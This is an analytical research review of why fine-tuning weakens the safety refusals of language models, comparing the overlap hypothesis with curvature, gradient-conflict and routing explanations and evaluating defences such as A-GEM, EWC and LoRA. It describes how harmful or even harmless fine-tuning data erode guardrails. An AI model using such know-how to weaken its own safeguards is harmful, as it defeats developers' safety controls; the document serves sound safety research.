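Training a model to summarize chats can weaken its refusals, even though a summary isn't the opposite of a refusal. Suppose the model refuses input a and is then trained to summarize input b, where r is the overlap between a and b. Represent the refusal and the summary as perpendicular output vectors u and v, each of length 1. Training on b changes the output on a from u to (1 − r²)u + rv. At r = 0.5, the refusal keeps 75% of its strength and is mixed with a summary at 50% strength. At r = 0.8, the refusal keeps only 36%, while the summary is at 80%.

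In all these cases, the change on a equals r times the error on b. If the model already gives the required answer on b, fine-tuning changes nothing, however large the overlap. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model loses much less safety when it trains on answers it wrote itself. The extra error in the example, which comes from a model that leans towards refusing b, may be unrealistic, because Hsiung and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the safety training, which should have kept the models from refusing Alpaca questions.

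The example also differs from the experiment in that it measures damage on the refusal example itself, whereas Hsiung and colleagues scored all their models on the same separate list of harmful prompts. Let h be one of those prompts, with a·h = 0.6 and b·h = 0.3. The output on h starts at −0.6 and ends at −0.6 + 0.3(1 + r), which is −0.27 for r = 0.1 and −0.06 for r = 0.8. More overlap still leaves the model less safe, but the difference is 0.21, compared with 1.33 on a. The update changes the output on h in proportion to b·h, which does not depend on the alignment data.

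If features were fixed, the gap between High-Sim and Low-Sim should therefore be small at most. A larger gap would require safety training to reshape the features so that refusals of harmful prompts in general depend on whatever the refusal examples share with the task. The overwriting account assumes this reshaping when it attributes refusals to a specific set of representations learned during alignment, but nobody has yet shown that it happens.

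The damage in the example is avoidable. Unless r = 1, there are weights that refuse a and also answer b:

$$w^{*} = -a + \frac{b - r\,a}{1-r}$$

At r = 0.8, these weights lie 3 units from the starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning stops after 1.8 units. Gradient descent takes the shorter route because the task data contain no information about a. A-GEM, one of the continual-learning methods that Alssum and colleagues adapted, is designed to protect a. When the dot product of the task gradient and the gradient on stored safety examples is negative, A-GEM subtracts the part of the task gradient that would increase the error on those examples.

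### Task similarity and forgetting

Researchers in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, have long asked whether similar tasks cause more forgetting, and their answers differ. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a 2013 study in which the effect of similarity was inconsistent across activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside a network) and two later studies that found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity.

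One of these, by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, contains a mathematical version of the overwriting account. Their model learns a first task normally. Its features are then frozen, and training on the second task changes only the last layer. One step of gradient descent changes the output on an old example x by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{(x',y')} \Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L(f(x'),y')}{\partial f}, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_{\mu} g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x')$$

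The sum runs over the new examples x′ with their targets y′, η is the learning rate, L is the error, and the g's are the frozen features. Θ measures how much two examples activate the same features. If it is zero for every new example, the old output cannot change. Ramasesh and colleagues conclude that shared features are necessary for forgetting in this model but not sufficient, since training again on the original data involves complete overlap and causes no forgetting.

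They also tested networks on small photographs. Networks first learned to tell two classes apart, then trained on data that blended this task with a dissimilar one in varying proportions. They forgot the first task most when the blend was intermediate. In another test, a network learned six broad categories, and the team then changed which species made up the two categories of smaller mammals. Of the four unchanged categories, the network forgot large carnivores most. The overwriting account would predict this, because large carnivores were the only other animal category and so the closest to the changed data.

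Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, also found that forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. They trained a "student" network on two tasks in turn, each generated by a small "teacher" network, which let them set the similarity exactly. Forgetting was mild when the teachers' features were perpendicular or identical. However, the student had separate output weights for each task. A language model uses the same output weights for refusals and summaries, so it is less able to keep them separate.

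Lee and colleagues distinguish similarity in features from similarity in readouts, which are the mappings from features to outputs. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, separates the two in a linear model with one set of output weights. If ρₐ is the correlation between the tasks' features and ρ_b the correlation between their readouts, his result implies that the average forgetting is

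$$F = \rho_a^2\,(1 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + \rho_a^2)$$

A value of 0 means that the network's performance on the first task is intact, and 1 means that it does no better on that task than before any training.

| Feature similarity | Opposite readouts (−1) | Unrelated readouts (0) | Same readouts (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 2.07 | 1.05 | 0.03 |
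| 1.0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Hiratani studied correlations from 0 to 1, so the column for opposite readouts extends his formula beyond the range he considered. Its values are the squares of the changes in the example with one output, such as 0.75² = 0.56 at r = 0.5. The column for unrelated readouts matches the example with the refusal and the summary in the same way. In the last column, the formula counts a refusal that moves from −1 to −1.25 as an error, although a firmer refusal is no loss of safety.

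Under the formula, forgetting peaks at intermediate feature similarity only when the readout correlation exceeds about 0.94, meaning that the two tasks require nearly the same outputs from their features. Otherwise, forgetting rises steadily with feature similarity. Refusals and useful answers share fluent English and a polite tone, but they probably differ too much to reach that threshold. Greater overlap between refusals and task data should therefore mean more forgetting under this model, as Hsiung and colleagues expect.

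Hiratani found the same pattern in a neural network trained on handwritten digits. Rearranging the input pixels between tasks reduced performance on the first task only slightly, but changing the required outputs reduced it to below chance.

*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect of similarity on forgetting also depends on model size. In its linear model, the second task rotates the first task's inputs but keeps its answers. Intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting when the model has far more parameters than it needs. When the model has barely enough to fit the data, forgetting falls steadily as similarity rises. Since the two tasks' answers never conflict, this result has little bearing on refusals.

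A peak at intermediate similarity is a weak explanation for the odd results on Alpaca, where models aligned on random safety examples were usually the least safe. A random subset contains both close and distant examples, so only its average similarity is intermediate. Refusals and Alpaca answers are also unlikely to meet the condition for a peak in Hiratani's formula.

Another result from Ramasesh and colleagues fits less well with Hsiung and colleagues' argument, because it shows that similarity depends on what a network has already learned. When the first task involved only animals or only objects, a similar second task caused less forgetting. When the first task included both, the network had to learn to separate them, and a second task with two objects then caused more forgetting of the old object categories than of the animals. Adding a third category of assorted other images to the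 first task reduced forgetting by making the network more likely to represent new material differently.

Safety alignment is a task of this kind, since the model has to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. Alignment may therefore move refusals away from Alpaca questions in representation space. Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity in a model without safety training, but the overwriting would happen in the aligned model. Recomputing the similarities in each aligned model would show whether the High-Sim examples are still closer to the task.

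### Bounds on safety and capability

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* gives a theory of safety loss in language models specifically, which the studies of forgetting do not. Chen and colleagues analyse two ways to protect safety during fine-tuning. One limits the model's error on safety examples, and the other limits how far the weights can move.

To limit the error on safety examples, the provider mixes them into the downstream data, as in the SafeInstr defence. The original safety data may be unavailable, so the theory allows for a substitute, or proxy, set. Training minimises

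$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{proxy}}(\theta)$$

Each L is the average negative log-probability of the desired answers, and λ is the weight on safety. The safety gap G_s is how much worse the fine-tuned model predicts the original safety answers than an ideal model would. The capability gap G_f is the same measure for the task's answers.

The analysis makes two assumptions. One is that log-probabilities are bounded by a constant C. As printed, this is only an upper limit, which any probability satisfies, but the proof needs a limit on their size, so no answer can be close to impossible. The other is that the model can produce the desired distribution of answers for each input. The theorems also assume that training finds the best possible weights. Under these conditions,

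$$G_s = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O\big(\lVert \hat D - D_s\rVert_{TV}\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu_s - \hat\mu\rVert_{TV}\big) + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(\mu_s \,|\, \hat\mu)\big)$$

D_s and μ_s are the distributions of prompts and answers in the original safety data, and D̂ and μ̂ are those in the proxy data. Total variation (TV) and Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measure how much two distributions differ. The bound on safety loss is lower when safety has more weight and when the proxy data resemble the original, but it has no term for the downstream data.

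They appear in the bound on capability:

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both}} \hat D(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers prompts that can occur in both the proxy safety data and the task data. Chen and colleagues call this context overlap. For each shared prompt, the sum multiplies how common the prompt is in the safety data by how far the safe answers diverge from the task's answers μ_f. If the answers are the same in both datasets, shared prompts add nothing to the sum, much as overlap did no harm in the linear example when both targets were −1.

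The paper discusses two kinds of similarity, which are easy to confuse with each other and with the overlap that Hsiung and colleagues measure.

| Quantity | What it compares | Effect of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy similarity (Chen and colleagues) | Original and substitute safety data | Lower bound on safety loss |
| Context overlap (Chen and colleagues) | Prompts in the substitute safety data and the task data | Can raise the bound on capability loss |
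| Representation overlap (Hsiung and colleagues) | Original safety data and task data | Usually a less durable guardrail in the experiments |

Chen and colleagues write that more context overlap leads to less safety after fine-tuning. Their bounds support this only indirectly. To guarantee a capability gap of at most g, a provider has to keep λ at or below g/K, where K is the sum in the capability bound. The first term of the safety bound, 2C/λ in the proof, is then at least 2CK/g. Doubling the conflict on shared prompts doubles this term. But these are upper limits, and a looser limit does not prove that the model becomes less safe.

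The theory also leaves out the mechanism that Hsiung and colleagues propose. Context overlap counts only identical prompts, so two requests that differ by one word do not overlap. The proof of the capability bound compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task's answers to every task prompt and safe answers to everything else, with no interference between similar prompts. When λ is 0, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the first term of the safety bound is infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee for the comparisons without added defences, which are most of the evidence for the overlap hypothesis.

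Limiting how far the weights can move requires no safety data during fine-tuning. If the weights stay within a distance ε of the aligned weights θ_s, and the safety error changes by at most L_s per unit of distance in that region, then

$$G_s(\theta) \le L_s\,\varepsilon + G_s(\theta_s)$$

This follows almost directly from the assumption about L_s. The sensitivity L_s is also central to curvature-based explanations of safety loss, which don't require the datasets to overlap. The matching bound on capability assumes that a constant L′ limits how abruptly the gradient of the task error changes near θ_s. It then guarantees an improvement of at least the squared length of that gradient divided by 2L′. The proof uses a step as long as the gradient's length divided by L′, so the guarantee holds only if ε allows a step that long. Neither bound contains a measure of similarity between datasets.

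Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B but did not measure refusals. They used Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, as their "alignment" data. They then fine-tuned the resulting model with LoRA on 20,000 examples from each downstream dataset and defined the safety gap as the increase in the model's error on Orca answers. This measures whether a model still answers like GPT-4, and a model could have a small gap while complying with harmful requests.

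The result on proxy similarity is fairly convincing within those limits. Two versions of Alpaca have the same prompts, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in one and the older text-davinci-003 wrote them in the other, so comparing them isolates the effect of the answers. As a substitute for Orca, the GPT-4 version gave a smaller alignment gap than the text-davinci-003 version at every positive λ tested, and Orca itself did better still.

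The test of context overlap is weaker. Fine-tuning on Commitpackft, a set of code changes, produced the smallest capability gap, while Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's, produced a larger one. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap, but code changes also differ from general instructions in many other ways, such as how predictable the answers are. They also judged overlap by the prompts' general subject rather than by counting shared prompts, although the theorem concerns only shared prompts.

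### Harmfulness during training

Hsiung and colleagues tested their account by scoring three Llama-2-7B models at intervals during fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. Each model had already learned to refuse harmful requests by training on 1,000 safety examples. The last row of the table comes from the main results.

| Updates | High-Sim | Random | Low-Sim | High-Sim minus Low-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
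| 0 | 21.67% | 21.67% | 21.33% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 73.33% | 70.33% | 70.33% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 77.67% | 78.00% | 75.33% | 2.3 |
| 15 | 83.33% | 80.00% | 78.00% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 82.00% | 79.33% | 79.00% | 3.0 |
| 25 (main results) | 76.67% | 76.33% | 76.33% | 0.3 |

They conclude that the High-Sim model degrades faster and settles at a higher level of harmfulness. The Low-Sim model does score as safer after 5 to 20 updates, but the evidence for both claims is weak. After five updates, the 3-point gap is about nine answers out of 300, less than one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. After ten, the Random model is slightly less safe than the High-Sim model. The later rows come from the same three models, so they are not independent tests.

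The main results contradict the claim about the final level, since they show a gap of a single answer. Their High-Sim score is also more than 5 points lower than the score after 20 updates. Either harmfulness was still changing, or the main results come from a separate run with a different outcome. Either way, the series is weak evidence of a lasting difference.

The test also takes its first measurement after the start too late to measure speed well. It comes after five updates, one complete pass through the data, when all three scores have already risen by about 50 points, which is most of the collapse. Scores after each of the first five updates would show whether the High-Sim model failed sooner. The starting scores are also uncertain because they match the doubtful averages in the main results.

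The kind of similarity that looks worst can depend on when forgetting is measured. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, identical tasks could cause temporary forgetting that later disappeared, so the kind of similarity that best limited peak forgetting differed from the kind that best limited forgetting at the end of training. An early gap that closes would fit this pattern, but it would be a difference in speed rather than in how much safety finally remains.

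Even a clear gap would not show that overwriting is the cause, since a guardrail made fragile by narrow examples should also fail faster. Openly harmful data also train the model directly to comply with harmful requests, whereas the overwriting explanation is meant to cover how training on useful, harmless data damages refusals. The same series of measurements on SAMSum or Alpaca would be more relevant.

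### Direct tests of the mechanism

The easiest direct test would be to track which refusals fail first. If fine-tuning overwrites shared features, the model should start answering harmful prompts whose representations are close to the fine-tuning task before it answers more distant ones. If the cause is instead a narrow guardrail, refusals would more plausibly fail first on prompts far from the safety examples. Researchers could test both predictions in a single model by recording its answers to each prompt after every few updates. They would need to control for the type of harm and for how firmly the model refused each prompt before fine-tuning.

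Measuring gradients would test whether shared features lead to conflicting updates. The overwriting account predicts that the task gradient opposes the refusal gradient more strongly in High-Sim models than in Low-Sim ones. The comparison should continue over the first several updates, because a model that has learned its refusals well starts fine-tuning with almost no refusal gradient (exactly zero in the linear example). If the two kinds of model showed equal conflict but differed in safety, the account would be wrong or at least incomplete.

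Researchers could also separate overlap from conflict by varying the answers in the fine-tuning data. They could choose harmless prompts whose representations are close to those of the refused prompts, and fine-tune three copies of one model on them. One copy would learn new answers, another would learn answers the model had written itself, and the third would learn refusals. All three sets of prompts would be equally close to the safety data. The account predicts that the first copy would lose much of its safety, the second would change little, and the third would refuse more strongly but become less useful.

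Ramasesh and colleagues trained models on a second task, then reset groups of layers to their values from before that training. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much of the accuracy on the first task, more than resetting the same number nearest the input. Researchers could use a similar test on language models to show that changes to particular weights cause the loss of refusals. They would identify the weights that matter most to refusals before fine-tuning, then reset them afterwards. Resetting an equal number of other weights would be the control.

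Freezing the refusal weights during fine-tuning would be a stricter test. If updates to those weights explain why High-Sim models become less safe, freezing them should remove most of the safety gap between High-Sim and Low-Sim models. Hsiung and colleagues suggest related future work that would compare the two models' task vectors (the differences between a model's weights before and after training) to find the neurons that fine-tuning erodes most.

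## Safety loss that overlap does not explain

Springer and colleagues argue that overlap is not the whole cause of safety loss, and that fine-tuning on data unlike the refusals in the safety-alignment data can also do harm. They describe the loss as systematic, rapid and "task-dependent (not similarity based)", and attribute it to the curvature of the path that a model's weights follow during fine-tuning.

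### How the path can bend

Springer and colleagues argue that safety depends on only a few directions in the space of possible weight changes. Because a model has billions of weights, two unrelated directions in that space are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. Fine-tuning on a task unrelated to safety should therefore start by moving the weights in a harmless direction. But the task's gradient changes as the weights move, so the path curves, possibly into the directions that matter for safety.

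To make this precise, they define a safety skill by a set of prompts with ideal answers. Safety loss is the fall in the average log-probability of those answers. They assume that the aligned model starts out ideal, so a small weight change Δθ can only do harm, and the loss is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers to the safety prompts respond to each direction of weight change. The argument then needs three conditions:

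1. F has a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, so only a few directions are sensitive.
2. The task's first gradient, g, has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
3. As the weights follow the gradient, it turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ.

An example with two weights shows the effect. Let x and y be weights that both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −x + cxy, and the safety loss is ½λy², which depends only on y. The first gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x. As x grows, the gradient gains a component cx along y, so training starts to change y too. After a short time t, x is about t, y is about −ct²/2, and the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16.

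If a task's first gradient already points partly along y, then y instead grows in proportion to t, and the safety loss grows with t². Springer and colleagues treat this as the easy case, in which a task directly changes behaviour that matters for safety.

### Proofs and measurements

The general proof follows the same steps. It expands the path of the weights θ(t) around their starting point θ*:

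$$\theta(t)-\theta^{*} = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

The second condition means that the first term moves the weights very little in the sensitive directions. The third means that the next term moves them in those directions by at least γt²/2, measured on a scale that already includes the sensitivity. The safety loss depends on the square of this distance, so it grows with γ²t⁴.

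However, the published proof has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³ from the t⁴ term, which is the smaller of the two when t is small. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at the very start of training, where the result is supposed to hold. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The fourth-power law may be right in general, but this proof doesn't establish it. Springer and colleagues also extend the result to sensitive directions that rotate during training, but the extension holds only if γ exceeds a constant that they do not measure.

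Their experiments test only the first condition. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that its eigenvalues fall steeply. Some concentration was inevitable, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. *When Safety Routing Breaks* has a more informative comparison, between 100 safety prompts and 100 science questions. The largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured total for the safety prompts and 27% for the science questions.

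The claim that damage is inevitable depends on the third condition, which neither team measured. Springer and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding. But testing the condition only requires the change in the gradient along the gradient's own direction, which a researcher could approximate by computing the gradient before and after one small step. Springer and colleagues' Overlap Score shows that the weights had moved in sensitive directions by the end of some kinds of fine-tuning, but not whether they moved that way from the start or turned toward those directions later.

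Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, which allows a rough check on the timing. They measured how far the weights moved in the direction that training on harmful answers would take them. This movement was fast at first and then slowed, whereas movement along a path that curves toward harm should start slowly. A reward model's safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast phase, then dropped below 1. The late drop fits the idea that harm grows faster than distance, but the early movement doesn't fit the idea of a harmless start. The check is rough because the direction of harmful training may not be one of the sensitive directions in F.

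### What "not similarity based" rests on

The phrase appears in a summary of earlier research, before the theory begins, and none of the experiments tests it. Springer and colleagues use "similarity" to mean closeness between the task data and the safety data, which is much the same idea as overlap. They cite two studies against it. One is *Your Task May Vary*, by Hsiung and the same co-authors who propose the overlap hypothesis. The other, by He and colleagues, uses scores that measure similarity, though to harmful examples.

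The same paper's review of related work includes evidence for overlap as a cause. According to Springer and colleagues, Das and colleagues found in 2025 that overlap between fine-tuning data and safety data speeds up safety loss.

In a further argument, Springer and colleagues imagine that fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a random direction. They write that similarity between datasets should then predict safety loss, and that real results contradict this prediction. But the prediction does not follow, because a random direction has no connection to any dataset.

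The experiments also use chat models released by Meta and Alibaba and don't vary their alignment data, so they can't show whether refusals similar to the fine-tuning task make the guardrail less durable. The theory doesn't rule this out, because F depends on the safety examples, and different examples could make a model more or less sensitive to the same task. Overlapping data might also make the first gradient point in a sensitive direction. According to the theory, a model can lose safety even when the first gradient doesn't point that way, if the three conditions hold.

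### Examples with little gradient conflict

*When Safety Routing Breaks* examines a related explanation, that harmless examples do damage when their gradients conflict with safety. The team gave one copy each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra training on 256 safety examples. They trained a second copy of each on about 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. All four copies then gave unsafe answers to 0% of HEx-PHI prompts. After five epochs on 100 Alpaca examples, the unsafe rate rose to 86% for the Llama copy trained on 256 safety examples and 60% for the one trained on about 10,000. The rates for the matching Qwen copies rose to 72% and 68%.

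The team then used the scoring methods of He and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The table shows the percentage of Llama's answers that were unsafe after fine-tuning.

| Version of Llama | 100 random examples | 100 lowest-conflict, He's method | 100 lowest-conflict, Guan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.20 | 52.70 | 66.67 |
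| 256 safety examples | 83.00 | 54.20 | 61.82 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.40 | 54.55 | 70.61 |

The version with 256 safety examples scored 83.00% after fine-tuning on random examples and 54.20% after fine-tuning on low-conflict ones, so choosing low-conflict examples avoided about a third of the damage. Elsewhere the paper gives scores of 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6% for fine-tuning the same three versions on 100 Alpaca examples, so repeated runs seem to differ by up to 4 points, far less than the 29-point reduction. In one case, though, low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones (70.61% against 63.40%).

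The team concludes that gradient conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it. That may be too strong. The method from He et al. compares an example's gradient with those of harmful examples, so a low score means that the two differ. Training on the example could still make the model less likely to refuse, and the paper doesn't report how much conflict remained in the selected sets.

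These results are not evidence for or against the overlap hypothesis either, because neither scoring method uses the alignment data. The paper lists Hsiung and colleagues among those who attribute safety loss to gradient conflict, but the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues compared representations.

Another of the team's results fits less well with overlap as a main cause. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the Qwen copy with 256 safety examples to only 0.1% when they used LoRA, compared with 72.4% when they updated all the weights. The matching Llama copy rose to 24.5% with LoRA, compared with 85.7%. The alignment set and the fine-tuning dataset were the same in each pair, so a difference in overlap can hardly explain the gaps. By comparison, choosing Low-Sim over High-Sim examples made an average difference of 5.8 points in the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues.

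LoRA protected the models less well over longer training. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, the two copies trained with LoRA gave unsafe answers to 21% and 59% of the prompts. Updating all the weights was also unusually damaging, lowering the Llama copy's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66% to 52% after only 100 examples. Some of the safety loss may therefore be part of a broader loss of ability.

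### Whether refusals are erased

According to *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. After training on 100 examples, the largest eigenvalue of F in one part of the final layer had grown by a factor of 11.2 for safety prompts and only 1.2 for science questions.

The team also found that refusals are easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. Even without further training, making the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama copy with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000. This is evidence against a literal reading of the overwriting account, since a phrase could hardly restore refusals that fine-tuning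 had erased. A milder version is still possible, in which training on similar data weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing.

In one experiment, copying the final layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the preference for refusing at the first word. This doesn't show where in the network the damage lay, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the first word, and copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage was.

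### Mathematics, code and classification

Training on mathematics problems or computer code can greatly damage a model's safety, even though neither looks anything like refusals. Alssum and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a publicly available safety dataset. Half were harmful prompts with refusals, and half were harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on school mathematics, Python code or SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three benchmarks, for ordinary fine-tuning and two defences.

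| Method | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code | Classification (SST2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 46.4 | 6.2 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The figure for classification may be low because the answers are labels. Each example gives the model very little text to learn from, and a model that replies to a harmful request with a label gives no harmful help. The guardrail wasn't especially secure after this task. When harmful examples made up 10% of the data, the success rate rose to 78.3%, slightly more than the 76.7% for mathematics.

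Results from 2026 vary more. Springer and colleagues updated all the weights of two small models and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |

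Fine-tuning on mathematics reduced safety most in Qwen and least in Llama. After LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama's harmfulness rating was 1.10, no higher than before, which contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the safety loss from fine-tuning on mathematics and science questions was often temporary.

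None of these papers reports how similar the tasks were to the alignment data. The tasks' looking different doesn't establish low overlap, since texts on unrelated subjects can have similar vectors. The experiment by Alssum and colleagues would be the easiest to check because its alignment data are public, so the three tasks could be ranked by their average cosine similarity to the WildJailbreak refusals. If mathematics were the most distant, it would be a clear case of severe safety loss with little overlap.

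### Conflict or general drift

The two defences in the table help to test whether safety loss comes from gradient conflict or from general drift, in which any sustained training would eventually move a model away from its safe state. A-GEM removes only the part of an update that conflicts with stored refusals. If drift without conflict were enough to make the model unsafe, A-GEM should have failed, but it kept the attack success rate below 2% on all three tasks. The model's mathematics accuracy was 22.6% with A-GEM, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

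Damaging updates therefore probably conflict with refusals when they occur. This is consistent with low-conflict examples breaking safety if the conflict develops during training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* scores examples once, presumably before fine-tuning begins, and the curvature argument is that a gradient can change direction later.

The weaker results for EWC (elastic weight consolidation) fit this explanation, because EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety at the start and doesn't update its estimate of which weights matter as training proceeds. It also ignores interactions between weights, and its success depends on the size of the penalty, so it may have failed on mathematics for other reasons. A-GEM's success is harder to reconcile with the claim by Springer and colleagues that defences based on gradients alone are insufficient. They say such a defence might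 work if it tracked the sensitive directions throughout training, and A-GEM comes close to this by recomputing the safety gradient at every step.

Safety loss also depends heavily on which examples are used. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly steadily moved the weights of three models in the same direction as training on harmful data, and that larger datasets moved them further. But when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 Dolly examples rated safest by their own scoring method, 4.7% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 79.8% for the 1,000 rated riskiest. Fine-tuning on some harmless data can evidently cause little loss of safety, at least with LoRA.

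### Cause or severity

Overlap is probably not a necessary cause of safety loss. The best evidence is an experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, in which models aligned on the refusals least similar to the fine-tuning tasks still kept only 43% of their safe answers on average. But those refusals were the least similar in one pool, and may still have been fairly close to the tasks. Nobody has yet reported severe safety loss with a measured overlap near zero.

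Overlap also does not seem to be sufficient to cause safety loss. The similarity between Alpaca and the 256 safety examples was the same in both cases, but safety collapsed when the team updated all of Qwen's weights and barely declined with LoRA. The evidence best fits the view that overlap changes how severe the loss is, by several points in the existing experiments. The training method and the choice of fine-tuning examples can each change it by tens of points.

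Defenders of the overlap hypothesis can reply that the studies of curvature, routing, mathematics and code don't contradict their main result, because none of those studies varies only the similarity between the refusals and the fine-tuning data.

A defender of the overlap explanation could also use the curvature argument. In the two-weight example, the path bends only if c is not zero, meaning that the task's loss depends on both weights together. Tasks that share features with refusals might well have a larger c, and overlap would then help determine how sharply the path bends. Researchers could test this by estimating γ for High-Sim and Low-Sim models on the same task. Even a positive result would not show that similarity is the root cause, because γ could also be large for reasons unrelated to the alignment data.

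## Size, diversity and similarity of safety data

Developers can control the size and diversity of a safety dataset as well as its similarity to the downstream task. Collecting more examples or more varied ones could also help refusals survive fine-tuning, and unlike choosing dissimilar examples, it does not require knowing the task in advance.

### The full pool and the Low-Sim subset

Hsiung and colleagues aligned each base model on all 7,774 safety examples and on the smaller subsets. They note that more safety data tended to produce safer models. They don't discuss whether a developer should keep the whole pool or only the 5,000 examples least similar to the task, but we can compare the two options using their scores. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and a positive number means that the model aligned on the full pool was safer after fine-tuning.

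| Base model | Lists | Openly harmful | Alpaca | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.3 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −2.7 | −11.3 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −6.3 | −4.3 | −0.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.3 | −6.7 | −1.0 | 3.3 |

The full pool gave the safer model in 11 of the 20 comparisons, but the result depends on the task. On the two ordinary tasks, Alpaca and SAMSum, the full-pool model was safer in eight of ten comparisons, with an average advantage of 5.6 points. On the two small datasets, the Low-Sim model was safer in seven of ten, with an average advantage of 2.2 points.

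Only three of these differences are significant in an unpaired test. Two favour the full pool (Llama-2-13B on Alpaca and SAMSum) and one favours Low-Sim (Gemma-2-2B on openly harmful data). The models aligned on the full pool also started about 2 points safer on average, which may explain part of their advantage on ordinary tasks.

Still, a developer who expects ordinary fine-tuning has little reason to discard the similar examples. Keeping them did not make the models less useful. Among the Llama and Gemma models, the full-pool version scored higher on usefulness in seven of the eight comparisons on Alpaca and SAMSum. However, neither usefulness measure covers wrongful refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and more training on refusals could well make such refusals more common.

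The results are less clear when the provider adds a defence during fine-tuning. The team tested this only on Llama-2-7B. With SafeInstr, which mixes in ordinary safety examples, the Low-Sim model was safer than the full-pool model on all four tasks, by 2.7 points on average. With the backdoor defence, the full-pool model was safer on three of the four tasks and 1.7 points safer on average.

### What the most similar examples contribute

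The Low-Sim subset of 5,000 is the full pool without the 2,774 examples closest to the task, so comparing the two shows what those examples add. Comparing the full pool with the High-Sim subset shows what the 2,774 most distant examples add, and comparing it with the Random subset shows what 2,774 random examples add. The table gives the average fall in the harmfulness score across the five base models, in percentage points.

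| Examples added to the other 5,000 | Alpaca and SAMSum | Lists and openly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,774 closest to the task | 5.6 | −2.2 |
| A random 2,774 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| The 2,774 most distant from the task | 10.8 | 2.4 |

The distant examples made the guardrail more durable than the close ones did, as the overlap hypothesis predicts. But on ordinary tasks, even the closest examples improved durability. This suggests that similarity makes a safety example less useful but not usually harmful. The small datasets may be an exception, although about half of the total loss there comes from Gemma-2-2B on openly harmful data.

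All three rows use the same five full-pool models. If those models happened to be unusually safe, every number in the table would be too high, but the order of the rows would not change.

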